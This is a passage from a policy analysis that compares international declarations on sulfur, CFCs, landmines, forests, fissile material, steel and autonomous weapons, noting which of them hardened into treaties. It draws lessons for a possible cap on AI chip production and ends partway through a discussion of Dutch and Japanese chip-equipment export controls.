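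More than half of the eventual signatories had not joined the pledge, so it was not a complete list of willing governments. Some of the governments that had not joined may never have been invited to Ottawa.

The refusals were more informative because the governments explained them. Officials in the Reagan administration argued that the huge cost of cutting emissions was not justified without further study. The budget director, David Stockman, put the cost of eliminating acid rain at $21 billion, or $6,000 for every fish saved. The administration spent $28.8 million on research in a year, but a government can fund research whether or not it will ever accept an emissions limit.

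Britain objected to the terms. Days before the protocol, environment minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that the government aimed to make the same 30% cut by the end of the 1990s, several years later than the protocol required. He added that this would put emissions 47% below their 1970 peak (Hansard, 1985). These figures imply that British emissions fell by about 24% between 1970 and 1980, and a treaty with a 1980 base year gave Britain no credit for that. A country that had limited its chip factories before a cap would have the same complaint about a recent base year.

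Both refusals eventually ended. In 1990, Congress required American power stations to make deep cuts in sulfur dioxide. Most of the protocol's parties reported meeting the 30% target by 1993, and some went well beyond it. Because so many had intended to cut emissions anyway, a treaty that only screened its members, without changing what they did, would produce the same result.

### CFCs

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic circuits. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs destroy the ozone that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, limits how much each country may produce and consume. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a cap on AI chips, because governments told named factories in a few countries to make less of a profitable industrial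 product.

The Montreal Protocol was already binding when governments promised to go further in the Helsinki Declaration of 2 May 1989. As it stood before 1990, the protocol required its parties to return CFC production to 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998–99. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the governments were making the content of an agreement more demanding.

In the *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (United Nations Environment Programme, 1989), governments agreed to phase out the production and consumption of CFCs "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". They also agreed to phase out halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, "as soon as feasible", to speed up the development of substitutes, and to seek ways to fund technology transfer to developing countries.

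Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, counted 81 countries and the European Community in unanimous agreement (Tolba, 1989, *The Milestone of Helsinki*). Only 31 of the countries present were parties to the Montreal Protocol, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989). The others, including China and India, attended as observers and joined the declaration although they had no duty to limit CFCs.

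#### What had happened before Helsinki

The largest producers had already committed themselves. In March 1988, the chairman of Du Pont, a leading American CFC manufacturer, refused a request to stop making the chemicals. Then a scientific panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%. Three weeks after refusing, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The next month, manufacturers of foam food containers promised to switch to safer chemicals by the end of the year. That September, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a complete phase-out (*Los Angeles Times*, 1988).

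In early March 1989, two months before Helsinki, the environment ministers of the European Community agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that they had expected to agree on an 85% cut. The Community produced 400,000 of the 1.1 million metric tons of CFCs made worldwide each year. President George H. W. Bush announced the same target for the United States that month. Finland, which hosted the Helsinki meeting, planned to eliminate CFCs by 1998.

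In June 1989, a British minister told Parliament that the governments at Helsinki had endorsed the European Community's call to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century, and that Britain would now work to amend the treaty accordingly (Hansard, 1989). The declaration was not the source of that date, since the Community and the United States had already chosen it.

New scientific evidence explains much of the haste. At Helsinki, the American scientist Robert Watson reported that even if every country complied with the 1987 treaty, atmospheric chlorine would rise from about 3 parts per billion to more than 6 over the next few decades, and the Antarctic ozone hole would never close. Tolba credited the speed of the negotiations to this evidence and to public alarm about it.

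The meeting may still have had its own effect on timing and expectations. The parties set up a working group to draft the changes, and about 50 countries outside the treaty heard that the main producers expected CFCs to disappear. Companies deciding whether to invest in substitutes could be more confident of finding customers. The working group probably contributed more to the treaty than the wording of the declaration did.

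#### How the promise became a legal duty

The parties met again in London in June 1990. They agreed to cut CFC production to 50% of its 1986 level from 1995, to 15% from 1997 and to zero from 2000, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Producers could make extra CFCs, up to 15% of their 1986 output even after 2000, to supply developing countries' basic needs. Before London, the parties were bound only to the 50% cut, which did not apply until 1998–99.

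The parties adopted this CFC phase-out schedule as an "adjustment", a procedure in the Montreal Protocol for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers, though people often credit the phase-out to the "London Amendment". An adjustment binds every party without separate ratification, and this one took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission). The parties needed the amendment to add new chemicals and to create a fund for developing countries, and it could not take effect until at least 20 parties had ratified it.

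This helps explain why governments needed only 14 months to turn the Helsinki date into law. They already had a treaty in force, with agreed definitions, a base year and reporting rules, and they could change its numbers without sending each change to a national legislature as a new treaty. No such treaty exists for AI chips, so turning a declaration on chip output into law would take much more work. If one is negotiated, its drafters could copy the adjustment procedure, although governments that fear later cuts might then be more reluctant to join.

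#### Substitutes

Governments could agree to phase out CFCs completely because their industries had substitutes to sell. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so customers would not have switched voluntarily, and a company that had developed one had reason to welcome a law banning CFCs. A phase-out therefore threatened companies like Du Pont much less than it first appeared to.

Governments also made CFCs more expensive. In 1989 the US Congress passed a tax on CFCs of $1.37 a pound, about twice their price at the time, according to ILSR's *CFC Phaseout*. The tax would have roughly tripled what buyers paid, so a substitute could compete at up to about three times the untaxed price of CFCs. European aerosol manufacturers voluntarily agreed with the European Commission to cut their CFC use by 90% by the end of 1990.

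Some uses were harder to phase out. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the London meeting, told Parliament that medical aerosols for asthma needed an exemption, that nobody had found a replacement for halons in aircraft, and that it would be wrong to push workers into using solvents that had not been properly tested for toxicity (Hansard, 1990).

A cap on computing power would leave makers of AI chips without an acceptable substitute to sell. Customers buy the chips for their computing power, so any product that replaced the missing chips would defeat the purpose of the cap.

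#### Trade measures

The Montreal Protocol also made it costly to stay outside. From 1 January 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, and from 1993, exports to them. Parties were also to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from those countries. By the time of the London meeting, the 60 parties accounted for more than 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, so a country that stayed out would soon have had almost nobody to trade these products with.

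The bans grew more powerful as more countries joined, and they reduced the gain from moving a factory to a country without limits. But they also made it harder to tell why a government had joined. A government that ratified in 1991 might have been worried about the ozone layer or wanted to keep selling refrigerators. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call raises the same problem.

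#### The fund for poorer countries

China and India had refused to join the 1987 treaty, and their absence could have undone it. Under the rules that governments revised in London, a developing country could consume up to 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year before its own phase-out began. At that rate, the roughly 2 billion people in China and India could have used 600,000 metric tons a year, more than half of world production at the time. Developing countries feared that limits would hold back their young industries and leave them dependent on Western substitutes.

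The London meeting therefore created a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. Donors planned to give up to $240 million over three years, with some of the money depending on which countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The heads of the Chinese and Indian delegations said they would recommend the new terms to their governments. At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join and the parties increased the fund to $200 million, as Hansard (1991) records. India joined in 1992.

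The fund is a useful test of the Helsinki Declaration because the United States endorsed two very different promises in it. The promise on CFCs had a date, which the United States had already adopted. The promise on money was only to "seek to develop appropriate funding mechanisms", and the Bush administration declined to support the fund until a few weeks before the London meeting, according to Time's *Letting the Earth Breathe Easier*. For most of the year after the declaration, then, the American endorsement did not mean that the United States was willing to pay. China and India also endorsed the declaration, but they did not join the treaty until it came with funding.

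The ozone fund was also cheap, at about $80 million a year. In the earlier invented example of a chip cap 20% below plan, the fabricator and the chip designer together lost $58 billion a year, several hundred times as much even after allowing for inflation. The ozone fund also mostly paid poorer countries to avoid building an industry around CFCs, while rich producers bore their own costs. Under a chip cap, the richest producers would be asking for compensation.

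#### A second declaration

At the London meeting, the heads of some delegations issued another declaration, saying they were determined to end CFCs by 1997, three years earlier than the treaty required. An opposition politician, Bryan Gould, asked Patten why Britain had not signed it when, he said, every other member of the European Community had. Patten replied that only four members had signed, and that France, Italy and Ireland had not. Britain was committed to ending CFCs by 1997, except for medical uses. He suspected that nobody had asked him to sign because he was chairing the meeting and trying to keep everyone together.

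Britain's missing signature therefore did not mean that it was reluctant. The declaration was soon out of date. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties moved the binding deadline to the end of 1995, matching a commitment President Bush had made for the United States that February (EPA's *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). As in 1989, a major producer decided at home first, and the other parties wrote the date into law afterwards.

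### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines kill and injure civilians long after a war ends. In May 1996, governments met in Geneva to strengthen an older agreement on the use of these mines but failed to agree on a ban. About 40 countries wanted a ban and 57 wanted only limits, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Canada then invited the countries that favored a ban to a separate conference in Ottawa that October.

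Unlike any of the AI declarations, the Ottawa Declaration called for a treaty. Its signatories promised to work for a binding ban on anti-personnel mines as soon as they could get one, and meanwhile to lay fewer new mines with the aim of stopping altogether. Mark Moher, the Canadian ambassador who sent the text to the UN, wrote that 50 states had endorsed it (Moher, 1996, *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada*), although Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* puts the number at 48.

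An accompanying plan assigned Austria to write a first draft of the treaty and Canada to write a possible framework for checking compliance. Belgium would host a conference in June 1997, and ministers would return to Canada by December 1997 to sign the treaty. By comparison, the leaders who issued the September 2026 call on frontier AI did not assign any drafting work.

Many participants had already given something up. Belgium had passed a national ban on anti-personnel mines in 1995. The foreign ministers of Central America had recently decided to ban their production, use and trade throughout the region. Days before the conference, the European Union adopted a common moratorium on exports of the mines to any destination, promised to issue no new licenses for the technology to make them, and set aside 7 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for clearing them. Other European countries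 had begun to destroy their stocks or had set a date for doing so. A government that had destroyed its mines could not quickly replace them, so its endorsement in Ottawa added little to the commitment it had already shown.

Negotiators settled the treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December, more than twice as many as had endorsed the declaration. The treaty's preamble, as published by the Parliament of Guyana, cites the Ottawa Declaration and a second declaration from the Brussels conference.

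The case for a causal effect is stronger here than in the other three. Some governments already wanted a ban but had no forum in which they could get one, because reluctant governments could block it wherever the rules required consensus. The Ottawa conference brought the willing governments together, and the plan gave them a draft and a deadline. The conference probably did not change the minds of many governments that were using large numbers of mines. The 70 or so extra signatories are harder to explain. Some may have responded to campaigners and to the growing number of supporters, while others made no mines and gave up little by signing.

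The United States urged other governments towards a ban but did not sign the treaty, which covered weapons its own army wanted to keep. At the time of the Ottawa conference, it was proposing a UN resolution in favor of an international agreement to prohibit anti-personnel mines. Less than a year later, it joined the Oslo talks and asked for changes to the draft, including permission to keep using mines in Korea. The other governments overwhelmingly rejected the changes, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all held or made large numbers of mines, also stayed out.

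Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that governments tend to build binding rules on non-binding ones when the powerful states agree, and to use one kind of rule against the other when those states disagree. The space and CFC cases fit the first pattern well. The landmine case is closer to the second, because supporters of a ban used their declaration to get around the weaker limits from the Geneva meeting. They still got a treaty, but most of the main military powers did not join.

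A mine ban can do a lot of good without every country joining, because a country that stops laying mines protects its own civilians whatever its neighbors do. But the ban still depends on members feeling safe enough to keep it. The treaty had 164 parties as of July 2024, according to CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. A chip cap that left out China would give its members a similar worry, probably sooner, because a rival's extra chips would start to matter within a year or two of being made.

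## Declarations that no binding treaty followed

The declarations on outer space, sulfur, CFCs and landmines are well known partly because treaties came after them. No binding treaty has followed the declarations that governments published on forests, nuclear material, steel and autonomous weapons. In each case, a government whose consent mattered would have lost something under a binding rule. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a harder case, because its drafters never meant it to be a treaty but many people credit it with large effects.

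### Forests

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments opened binding conventions on climate change and biodiversity for signature. They agreed only to a "non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles" for forests, usually called the Forest Principles. The United States had proposed a forest convention in 1990, and other rich countries also wanted one.

Humphreys (1994) describes how developing countries, led by Malaysia and India, resisted a forest convention. Many of them earned money from timber and from farming on cleared land, and a convention would have given foreigners a say in how they used the land. The tropical forest countries offered to conserve some forest in return for money and technology. According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*, many developing countries also feared that even a non-binding text would become "soft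 law" that richer countries could use to attach conditions to aid and trade.

Many accounts blame developing countries' defense of their sovereignty for the failure of the UNCED forest negotiations. Davenport (2005), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, draws on interviews and documents from the period to attribute it to the United States, which led the negotiations. A treaty offered the United States too little benefit at home to justify what it would take to win over the opponents. If Davenport is right, even proposing a treaty can be cheap talk, because a government loses little by proposing limits that would fall mainly on other countries' land.

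The split between rich and poor countries can't be the whole explanation, because European governments also failed to agree on a forest treaty among themselves. They negotiated from 2011 to 2015 but could not agree on which organization would host the treaty. They settled that question in a second attempt from 2018 to 2021 but still could not reach consensus. *The legally binding agreement on forests in Europe* attributes the failure partly to the conflict between using forests for timber and keeping them for other purposes.

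The Forest Principles did lead to more diplomacy. The UN created a permanent forum in 2000, and its members agreed on four goals in 2006 and adopted another non-binding text in 2007 (Ripley, Davenport and colleagues, 2026, *Summary of the Twenty-First Session of the United Nations Forum on Forests*). One goal was to reverse the loss of forest cover, but in May 2026 the forum's secretariat reported that the world's forests had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years. Spending on sustainable forest management was $84 billion in 2023, compared with a need of $300 billion a year.

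Net forest loss is slower than in the 1990s, when it was between 8 and 11 million hectares a year, depending on the UN assessment. But tree planting in China accounts for part of the improvement, and it is hard to trace any of it to the Forest Principles.

### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons need fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), and only a few countries have plants that make it. A ban on producing more of it for weapons is therefore one of the closest arms control precedents for a cap on AI chips.

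In December 1993 the UN General Assembly recommended, without a vote, that governments negotiate a verifiable ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. India was one of the sponsors, and Pakistan did not object. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, reported that members had agreed on a mandate for the talks. They disagreed on whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, so the mandate left delegations free to raise the issue later.

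Everyone agreed to the wording because it postponed the main dispute, and the talks have barely started since. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. In 2009 the Conference agreed on a program of work that again included the ban, but never carried it out. At various times other members had tied the talks to other issues, and in 2004 the United States said it did not think anyone could verify the treaty effectively.

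Since 2009, Pakistan has been the main obstacle to a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. India has more plutonium, including a large amount from power reactors that international inspectors do not monitor, and a ban that covered only new production would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. Pakistan also objected to a 2008 decision by nuclear exporting countries that let India buy uranium abroad, which frees India's own uranium for weapons. A cap on new AI chips could provoke a similar complaint, since the countries with the most chips would keep them.

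Meanwhile, several nuclear powers stopped production on their own. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988, and made the halt official policy in 1992. Russia had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons by then, and it stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1994. Britain announced in 1995 that it had stopped, and France did the same in 1996. China seems to have stopped around 1990 but has never formally promised not to resume.

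Most of these halts required little sacrifice, because the Cold War had left the United States and Russia with far more material than they needed. France gave up more because it dismantled its plants, which would make restarting slow and expensive. The halts mostly followed from decisions about arsenal size, several made before 1993, so they are weak evidence that the UN resolution had any effect. Pakistan, by contrast, started its first plutonium production reactor at Khushab in about 1998 and had added three more by 2015.

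Pakistan's refusal also makes other governments' intentions harder to judge. One objection is enough to stop the Conference, so a government that would dislike the treaty can support it in public and let Pakistan take the blame. India says it favors negotiations but continues to produce plutonium for weapons, and an observer can't tell from this whether it would sign.

### Steel

By 2016 the world's steel mills could make far more steel than customers wanted. G20 leaders called for a forum on the problem at their Hangzhou summit that September, and in December 33 economies with more than 90% of world steel production set up the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity. Members shared data and agreed on principles, but the forum could not require any of them to close a mill.

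Excess steel capacity shrank at first. The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity (2017) estimated that capacity exceeded demand by about 737 million tonnes in 2016, out of a total capacity of 2,370 million. By 2019 the surplus was 440 million tonnes, according to EUROFER's *16 steel industry groups welcome agreement to continue international work* (2019). It then grew again. OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* gives a figure of 640 million tonnes for 2025 and projects 745 million for 2028. Silva's *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes* (2026) reports that total capacity reached 2,533 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, about 7% more than in 2016, and that the surplus could pass 700 million by the end of the year.

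Statisticians revise these estimates, so small differences between them mean little. Japan's trade ministry, for example, put the surplus at 700 million tonnes at its 2015 peak and 400 million in 2019, according to Gulf Times' *China differs with peers on steel capacity forum extension*. By any of these estimates, though, the surplus is now roughly back to where it was when the forum began.

The forum probably deserves little credit for the early improvement. *China's Capacity Reduction Reform and Its Impact on Producer Prices* (Chen, Ding and Mano, 2018) dates China's cuts in coal and steel capacity to a policy launched in late 2015, about a year before the forum existed. China also had its own reasons to cut, since its producer prices had been falling for more than fifty months. In 2016 it set a target of closing 100–150 million tonnes of steel capacity within five years.

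China later said that it had closed more than 150 million tonnes, or 114% of the net global reduction, a share above 100% because other countries added capacity. These figures imply a net global cut of about 132 million tonnes, less than half of the fall in the surplus between 2016 and 2019. Rising demand or revised estimates must account for the rest. Feng, in *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working*, reported on a study for Greenpeace which found that much of the capacity China closed had already been idle, and that the country's steel production rose by 1.2% in 2016.

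The steel forum never drafted a treaty, so no member had to block one. In October 2019, when most members wanted to extend the forum, China called for its dissolution. Binding limits would have fallen mainly on China, which makes about half the world's steel. Meeting its 2016 target alone meant finding new work for 500,000 people. According to the South China Morning Post's *China says it has done more than its share*, the commerce ministry argued that China was the only country to have imposed a mandatory target on itself and that others should share the burden.

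The United States had also publicly questioned the forum's value in 2018, the year it imposed tariffs on imported steel. Steel Market Update (2019) reported that after the Tokyo meeting, the American official Dennis Shea said solving the problem required the cooperation of the economies with the most capacity. Saudi Arabia left along with China, and India stepped back in 2020, according to the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity's *Ministerial Statement*. India had less reason than most to accept limits because it planned to expand its capacity to 300 million tonnes by 2030–31.

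The remaining members now use the forum mainly to protect themselves from steel made elsewhere. In October 2025 the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity (2025) started work on a framework for joint action, which Australia described as a step towards "a potential plurilateral agreement" in DFAT's *Australia chairs the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity* (2025). The members agreed on the framework, named the Milwaukee Framework, in September 2026. It includes trade measures against steel from countries with surpluses and tracing of where steel was first melted, according to IANS's *US-led steel forum targets global overcapacity* (2026). Members also agreed to reduce their own market-distorting subsidies, but they will do so through national law, and most of the surplus is in China.

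The forum did collect figures from its members on individual plants, although South Africa declined to share its details with the others. Members disclosed less about state aid, and none reported loans, guarantees or debt forgiveness from state banks on preferential terms. A non-binding forum can apparently get governments to report what their factories could produce, which would be useful for a chip cap, but has more trouble getting them to report how they support those factories.

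In USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026), fifteen trade ministers acknowledged that excess capacity had worsened since 2016 despite the G20's commitments. They agreed to start new groups for several industries, including "foundational" semiconductors, the older kinds of chip found in cars and appliances. These ministers are worried about subsidized chips from other countries, so their interest in restraining chip production is weak evidence that they would limit AI chips made at home.

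### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They confirmed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

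Governments gave up almost nothing by endorsing the 2019 principles. The laws of war already applied, and the US Defense Department had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. It is hard to name a weapon that any country canceled because of the principles, and armed forces have continued to develop autonomous drones.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the best chance so far to move from principles to a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, shows how broad the support was. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, delegates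 had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

At talks on autonomous weapons, the draft at around 2:00 on Saturday morning was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced it. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a group of experts will keep drafting until 2028, and its recommendation will cover whether the text should be binding.

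Løvold writes for a group that wants a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. A treaty would have limited both countries' freedom to develop weapons they expect to need against well-armed opponents, and Russia is fighting a war in which drones matter a great deal. Russia's refusal to negotiate is quite informative, because under the consensus rule it could have talked for two years and then rejected the result. However, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind, so the refusal may partly reflect bureaucratic caution.

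The motives of the 98 supporters are harder to interpret. Many have no autonomous weapons to give up, and some may have counted on Russia to stop the treaty. They could show their commitment by negotiating a treaty without the opponents, as supporters of a landmine ban did after an earlier review conference of this convention. If they conclude one in 2027, the 2019 principles will belong among the declarations that a treaty followed.

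### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 countries, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which concluded a conference on security. They stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the other countries to accept Europe's postwar borders. In exchange, it accepted a principle on respect for human rights and provisions on matters such as reuniting families and the working conditions of journalists.

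The political scientist Daniel Thomas made the best-known case for the Act's importance in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). The signatories had promised to publish the Act, and Soviet newspapers printed it, so citizens could read what their government had signed. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented violations and sent its reports to the other signatories. Activists elsewhere in Eastern Europe also cited the Act, including the Charter 77 movement in Czechoslovakia. The signatories had agreed to hold follow-up conferences, where Western diplomats could regularly raise these cases. Thomas argues that this pressure tied better relations with the West to human rights and helped end communist rule.

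There are good reasons to doubt how much of this the Act caused. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and by 1982 arrests and exile had forced the Moscow group to disband. For roughly a decade, the Soviet government broke its promise and punished people for saying so. Communist rule ended after years of economic stagnation and after Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force to save it. Solidarity, the Polish movement that did most to challenge a communist government from below, grew out of strikes over prices and working conditions.

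Dissidents could also draw on the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Soviet Union had ratified in 1973. Charter 77 relied on both the covenant and the Final Act, so it is difficult to separate their effects. But the covenant did not by itself give Western governments a series of conferences at which to embarrass Moscow, so the Act's follow-up meetings may have mattered more than the legal status of either text.

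The Act's military provisions have a clearer record. Signatories promised to give notice of maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and agreed to on-site inspections, still without a treaty. Governments can evidently make a declaration more precise and easier to check without making it legally binding.

Anyone who took the Soviet signature on the 1975 Helsinki Final Act as a sign that Moscow would respect human rights would have been wrong for at least ten years. If Thomas is right, the Act mattered because people the Soviet government did not control used it. The AI summits are held regularly, but no government has to answer at them for the promises it made at the previous one.

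### Comparing the two groups

The table compares the four declarations that were followed by treaties with the four that were not. It omits the Helsinki Final Act because nobody was trying to turn it into a treaty.

| Subject | Treaty followed? | Substitute for what states would give up | States whose consent mattered most | Compensation | Means of checking | Costly steps taken early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
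| Outer space | Yes | Missiles based on the ground | Two | None | Limited | A ban on nuclear tests in space |
| Sulfur | Yes | Cleaner fuels and filters | Many | None | Reported emissions | Strict rules for West German power stations |
| CFCs | Yes | New chemicals | A few producers, then China and India | A fund for poorer countries | Production and trade records | Phase-outs by the main producers |
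| Landmines | Yes | Other weapons, in part | Many | Help with clearing mines | Mostly states' own reports | National bans and destroyed stocks |
| Forests | No | Few | Many | Less than opponents wanted | Satellite images | Few |
| Fissile material | No | Existing stocks, for states with large ones | About nine | None | Inspection, though hidden plants are a problem | Halts by several nuclear powers, but not Pakistan |
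| Steel | No | None | China above all | None | Plant records | Chinese closures, partly of idle mills |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Remotely piloted weapons, in part | A few military powers | None | Very difficult, since autonomy depends on software | Few |

The availability of substitutes best separates the declarations that led to binding treaties from those that did not. Countries could generate electricity with less sulfur and run refrigerators without CFCs, but a country that closes steel mills has no replacement for the jobs. For fissile material, large existing stocks substitute for new production. The states that have them found it easy to stop producing, while Pakistan, which has much less material, refuses to stop.

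Having few producers helps less than one might expect. Dozens of countries emitted sulfur and still agreed on a treaty, while about nine could block a ban on fissile material and one of them has. Being able to verify compliance is not enough either. Inspectors can count steel mills, yet no treaty limits steel capacity, while the landmine treaty relies largely on what governments choose to report. Governments compensated opponents on a large scale only in the CFC case, where they needed China and India to join.

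Early sacrifices are a better guide, provided the right states make them. The largest CFC producers had decided to stop before the treaty changed. The nuclear powers that halted production also made sacrifices, mostly small ones, but observers could not infer Pakistan's willingness from them. This evidence is partly circular, since a government that has already made a sacrifice is by definition more willing than one that has not, but it can still help observers identify willing governments in advance.

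Negotiating rules matter too. The sulfur and landmine negotiators went ahead without the governments that refused, while those trying to ban fissile material or autonomous weapons have so far stayed in forums where one state can block an agreement. Leaving such a forum helps only if a treaty is worth having without every country, as it was for sulfur and landmines. That is less true of steel, because a country that closes mills mainly helps the mills that stay open elsewhere.

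A cap on chips is more like a cap on steel or fissile material than a cap on CFCs. Few countries make the chips and inspectors could count them, but the producers would have no substitute to sell and nobody has offered to compensate them.

None of these patterns is reliable. With eight cases and five conditions, at least one condition will probably seem to fit the outcomes by chance. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, so they may judge a substitute adequate because a treaty followed.

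### Why chosen cases give no base rate

Half of the eight declarations led to treaties only because the comparison includes four that did and four that did not. Estimating how often governments turn non-binding declarations into binding law would require tracking the outcomes of a complete list or a random sample of such declarations.

Choosing famous cases exaggerates how often declarations lead to treaties. In a hypothetical example, governments publish 200 declarations and 10 lead to treaties. Researchers would easily find those 10, because treaties often cite the declarations that came before them, but they might hear of only 10 of the other 190. Half of the declarations they knew about would then have led to treaties, although the true rate is 5%.

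Selected cases can still show which conditions are associated with success, just as medical researchers can compare patients with healthy people without learning how common the disease is. But how well a condition predicts success depends on the base rate, the share of all declarations that harden into binding treaties. Suppose substitutes were available for 75% of the declarations that hardened and 25% of those that did not, so that having a substitute triples the odds of hardening. A declaration on a product with a substitute would then have about a 14% chance of hardening if the base rate were 5%, and about a 56% chance if it were 30%.

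Recent declarations are also hard to classify, because they may still lead to a treaty. Counting them all as failures would understate how often declarations lead to treaties, and counting only declarations with a known outcome would overstate it.

### How often declarations harden

No dataset seems to record how many non-binding declarations, across all subjects, became treaties. Bradley and colleagues' collection of non-binding American agreements could supply a starting list, but it doesn't record what became of each one. Many of the agreements also concern routine cooperation that nobody would want to turn into a treaty.

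The UN General Assembly's human rights declarations are a better set to examine because they are few enough to list. Treaties followed at least seven of them.

| Subject | Declaration | Treaty adopted | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1963 | 1965 | 2 |
| Torture | 1975 | 1984 | 9 |
| Discrimination against women | 1967 | 1979 | 12 |
| Enforced disappearance | 1992 | 2006 | 14 |
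| Human rights in general | 1948 | 1966 | 18 |
| Children | 1959 | 1989 | 30 |
| Disabled people | 1975 | 2006 | 31 |

The median gap between a declaration and the treaty that followed it is 14 years. Only the declaration on racial discrimination led to a treaty within three years, the time from the Bletchley Declaration to late 2026, so the lack of an AI treaty by then is weak evidence that none will come.

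Governments met in 1977 to turn a 1967 declaration on asylum into a convention but failed. No treaty has followed the declarations on religious intolerance (1981), minorities (1992) or indigenous peoples (2007) either. With these four included, binding treaties followed 7 of 11 declarations, or 64%. Adding three more that no treaty followed, on youth (1965), social progress (1969) and the right of peoples to peace (1984), lowers the share to 50%. A complete list would probably lower it further, since declarations that no treaty followed are the easiest to leave out.

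Even a complete count of the declarations that led to treaties would be a poor guide to the chances of a treaty capping chip output. Human rights treaties seldom require a government to shrink a profitable industry, and many governments have ratified them without changing much. The share of declarations that lead to a treaty as costly as an output cap is probably much lower than the share that lead to any treaty, but nobody has counted it.

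## Actions that would show readiness to accept chip output limits

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking equipment since 2023, putting some of their own companies' income at risk. None of the AI declarations required a government to take a comparable risk. Still, the restrictions are weaker evidence than they seem that the two countries would also accept a cap on chip output.

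### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

Japan's trade ministry issued its export rules for chipmaking equipment on 23 May 2023, and they took effect two months later, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Exporters now need a license for 23 kinds of equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists 11 for depositing thin films on silicon, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

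The Dutch license requirement followed on 1 September 2023 and applies to deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. ASML has never shipped its newer extreme ultraviolet machines to China. A year later the minister extended the requirement to more DUV models (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). ASML expected no impact (Export Compliance Daily, *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*, 2024), probably because American rules already covered those machines.

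Both countries' rules apply to every destination. But Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) notes that Japan acted after talks with the United States and the Netherlands about further restricting exports to China.

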